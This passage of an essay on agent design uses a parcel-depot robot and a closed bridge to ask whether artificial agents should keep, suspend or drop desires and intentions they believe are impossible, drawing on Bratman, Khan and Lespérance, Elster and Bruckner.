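How the robot ranks its intentions against its desires also matters. Suppose that at 10:15 it takes on a job sorting parcels in the depot until noon. If its intentions outrank its desires, it keeps sorting when the bridge reopens, and its desire to make the delivery has no effect until noon. If its desires outrank its intentions, it leaves at once, but it would also abandon the delivery halfway for some other desire. So a robot that has kept its desire to make the delivery may still have a good reason to stay in the depot at 11:00.

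### Dormant commitments

An agent could instead keep the commitment itself but make it inactive. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) discusses personal assistants that are always present and must judge for themselves whether to act, ask, monitor, wait or do nothing. On this account, a lasting intention can lie dormant for hours, days or months until a change in the world makes it relevant. For example, an assistant might intend to help someone prepare for a meeting but do nothing until the day before.

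The bridge's reopening could prompt the robot to revisit its dormant commitment. The robot would then consider whether the delivery still matters, and might ask the laboratory whether a late sample would be useful. An agent that restored its goal automatically would skip this sensible step. Ferreira's assistants also act under a mandate that the person they serve can revoke, so the laboratory could end the robot's authority to deliver the sample while the bridge was closed.

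This design preserves a commitment rather than a desire, which causes a problem at 10:00. The assistant in the meeting example is waiting for the right moment, but the robot believes that moment will never come. If it still intends to deliver the sample, even dormantly, it violates Bratman's consistency norm. A designer could make the commitment conditional, so that the robot intends to deliver the sample *if the bridge is open*. Bratman's norm allows this even while the robot believes the bridge will stay closed. However, the designer has to anticipate the condition. If someone started a ferry service at 11:00 instead of reopening the bridge, a robot with the conditional intention would stay in the depot, whereas one that still desired the delivery could take the ferry.

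### Desires without prospects

A person may desire something that is permanently impossible. A widow may wish that her husband had lived to meet their grandchild. No plan could fulfil this wish, but it affects what she feels and says, and it would be strange to tell her that she doesn't really have it.

It is less clear what it means for a program to have such a desire. Paglieri and Castelfranchi define a goal as a representation that has the potential and the function of eventually guiding behaviour. The robot's desire at 10:00 fits this definition, because the bridge might reopen even though the robot believes it won't. The widow's wish fits it poorly. If the bridge never reopened and the robot never changed its mind, it might behave exactly the same whether it had kept the desire or deleted it. The two cases would differ only in what the robot would do if its beliefs changed.

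Whether that difference is worth preserving depends on how often the agent's beliefs about impossibility are wrong. Suppose that one notice of permanent closure in fifty is a mistake and that a delivery is worth 100. Keeping the desire after a closure notice is worth at most 2 on average. If the burden of storing and rechecking the desire outweighs that benefit, the designer should have the robot delete it.

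An impossible desire can also help an agent choose the next best goal. If the robot wants to deliver ten samples and one has broken, it should presumably deliver the other nine. Khan and Lespérance's procedure doesn't ensure this by itself, because the agent completely skips the goal of delivering all ten when no possible future satisfies it. It would deliver the nine only if its list also included a goal for fewer samples, or a separate goal for each.

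### Wanting a means

Suppose that at 9:00 the robot also wants a cool box, but only to carry this sample. At 10:00 it comes to believe that the sample will never reach the laboratory. According to the separation claim, it can still want the delivery. But it no longer has a reason to want the box, even though one is on the shelf beside it, because it no longer believes that anything would help with the delivery.

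A desire for a means must therefore depend on whether the agent believes the end is feasible. The premise that an agent may desire what it believes hopeless holds only for things the agent wants for their own sake. If a designer applied the premise to every desire, the robot would go on wanting cool boxes, maps and charged batteries for journeys it had given up.

In *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance store this dependence by recording a subgoal together with its parent goal, so the robot's list would contain "delivery" and, lower down, "delivery and box". When the agent drops a goal, it removes every entry that implies that goal. If the laboratory cancels the test and the robot drops the delivery, it also drops the box, but dropping the box leaves the delivery in place. In their own example, an agent wants to be rich, plans to work hard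 in order to be rich, and plans to be energetic in order to work hard. If she drops the goal of working hard, she also loses the goal of being energetic but still wants to be rich.

This method should also work when the end becomes impossible, if the framework can handle beliefs. At 10:00, no future that the robot considers possible includes the delivery, so none includes both the delivery and the box. Both entries become inactive and can become active again at 11:00.

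People sometimes come to want a means for its own sake. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may enjoy it so much that she keeps running after she stops caring about her weight. If she had stored the desire to run only as part of the desire to lose weight, she would have lost both together. An agent that can change in this way must be able to store the means as a separate desire.

### Intentions that keep coming back

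If an agent drops an intention but keeps the desire behind it, the agent may form the same hopeless intention again. This can't happen while the agent believes the goal is impossible and checks for that belief before adopting the goal. But an agent can fail repeatedly without concluding that the goal is impossible.

Suppose the robot wants to tell the laboratory about the delay by phone. At first it thinks it equally likely that the line is dead and that the line works but the laboratory answers only one call in five. After $n$ unanswered calls, the probability that the line works is

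$$\frac{0.5\times0.8^n}{0.5\times0.8^n+0.5}=\frac{0.8^n}{0.8^n+1}.$$

This is about 10 per cent after ten calls and 1 per cent after twenty, but never reaches zero. A rule that lets the robot stop only when it is certain of failure would keep it calling for ever. Treating each call as a separate intention and dropping it when it fails wouldn't help either, because the desire would lead to another call a minute later.

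The robot does better if it also considers the chance of an answer. Suppose it gains 20 points for an answer and loses 1 point for each call. The first call has a 10 per cent chance of an answer, so it gains 2 points on average and the robot should make it. After ten failures the chance is about 2 per cent, and the next call would gain only about 0.4 points on average. The robot should then stop calling, although it still wants to get through and still believes it might.

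The problem is worse if the desire influences the agent's beliefs. A gambler who badly wants to win back her losses may persuade herself that her luck is about to turn. Her intention to place another bet then passes the test of belief, but only because her desire produced the belief. Storing beliefs and desires separately doesn't prevent this. The agent also has to form its beliefs without consulting its desires, as a BOID agent does when its beliefs rank highest.

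Even a desire that never passes the test takes up attention. Khan and Lespérance's agent goes through its whole list at every step, which they acknowledge may waste resources. For a person, a hopeless desire can also be painful. These are reasons to ask whether an agent should sometimes drop the desire as well as the intention.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who stop wanting things because they can't get them. The fox changes its belief about the grapes, but Elster is mainly interested in cases where the person's preference changes. He calls the result an *adaptive preference*.

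Elster objects mainly to how the change comes about. A psychological process reduces the person's frustration by making her want less, without her choosing this or perhaps even noticing it. Her new preference is therefore not fully her own, and her contentment is poor evidence that she has lost nothing.

This matters for any theory that measures well-being by how far people get what they want. Suppose someone wants ten things and can have four of them. If she stops wanting the other six, the share of her wants that she satisfies rises from 40 per cent to 100 per cent, though she has nothing more than before. On such a theory, a government could apparently do people as much good by getting them to want less as by giving them what they want.

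Elster accepts some changes of this sort. Someone who moves to the countryside because she can't afford the city may learn from experience that she prefers the countryside. One sign that she has learned this is that she would stay even if the city became affordable, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the lost option returns. Elster also accepts that people can deliberately shape their own desires, as the Stoics recommended.

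The tendency to reverse makes the bridge example less clear-cut. At 10:00, a robot with sour grapes would stop wanting the delivery, but it might want it again at 11:00, just when a robot that had kept its desire would act on it. The two robots would differ mainly between those times. A robot that still wanted the delivery might check whether the notice was correct, or ask when somebody could repair the bridge. A robot that had stopped wanting it would have no reason to do either, so it might never learn that the bridge was open.

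Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences can respond to what is feasible and still be rational and worth pursuing. He counts as adaptive both the preferences people form in response to their options and those they change. This category is so broad that few preferences would be free of fault if fitting them to one's circumstances were always a fault. For example, someone who grows up by the sea may love sailing largely because it was available, and nobody would think this a reason for her to give it up.

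Adapting can also be sensible. A climber who loses a leg might spend years longing for summits she will never reach, or she might come to care about sailing instead. In the second case, she can satisfy her new desire and no longer suffers from the old one. It would be odd to tell her that her love of sailing doesn't count because she would prefer climbing if she could still climb.

Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by asking whether the person endorses them. The climber can look back at how she came to love sailing and be glad she did. The fox presumably could not endorse its dislike of the grapes if it admitted that it dislikes them because it can't reach them.

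A person's endorsement of a preference can itself be adaptive, which is a difficulty for Bruckner's approach. A woman whose family brought her up to think that university was not for people like her may sincerely endorse her lack of interest in it. A defender of the approach could require her endorsement to survive a full understanding of where her preference came from and what studying would be like. This would exclude some of the worst cases, but it would also bring Bruckner's position closer to Elster's, because the history of the preference would matter again. Elster's position also faces a difficulty, because the climber's change of heart doesn't seem any worse if it was gradual and mostly unconscious.

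Both philosophers can accept that an agent should sometimes give up a desire because of a belief about what is possible, but neither gives a reason for this to happen automatically whenever the belief changes. In Khan and Lespérance's framework, an agent keeps an impossible goal on its list until it performs a separate action to drop it. This is closer to what the philosophers recommend for people than the logics in which infeasible desires simply disappear. At 10:00 the robot could consider how often such notices are wrong, what the delivery is worth and how much effort it would take to keep checking, and then decide to give up the desire as well as the intention. It would then stay in the depot at 11:00, while a robot that had kept the desire would set out for the bridge.
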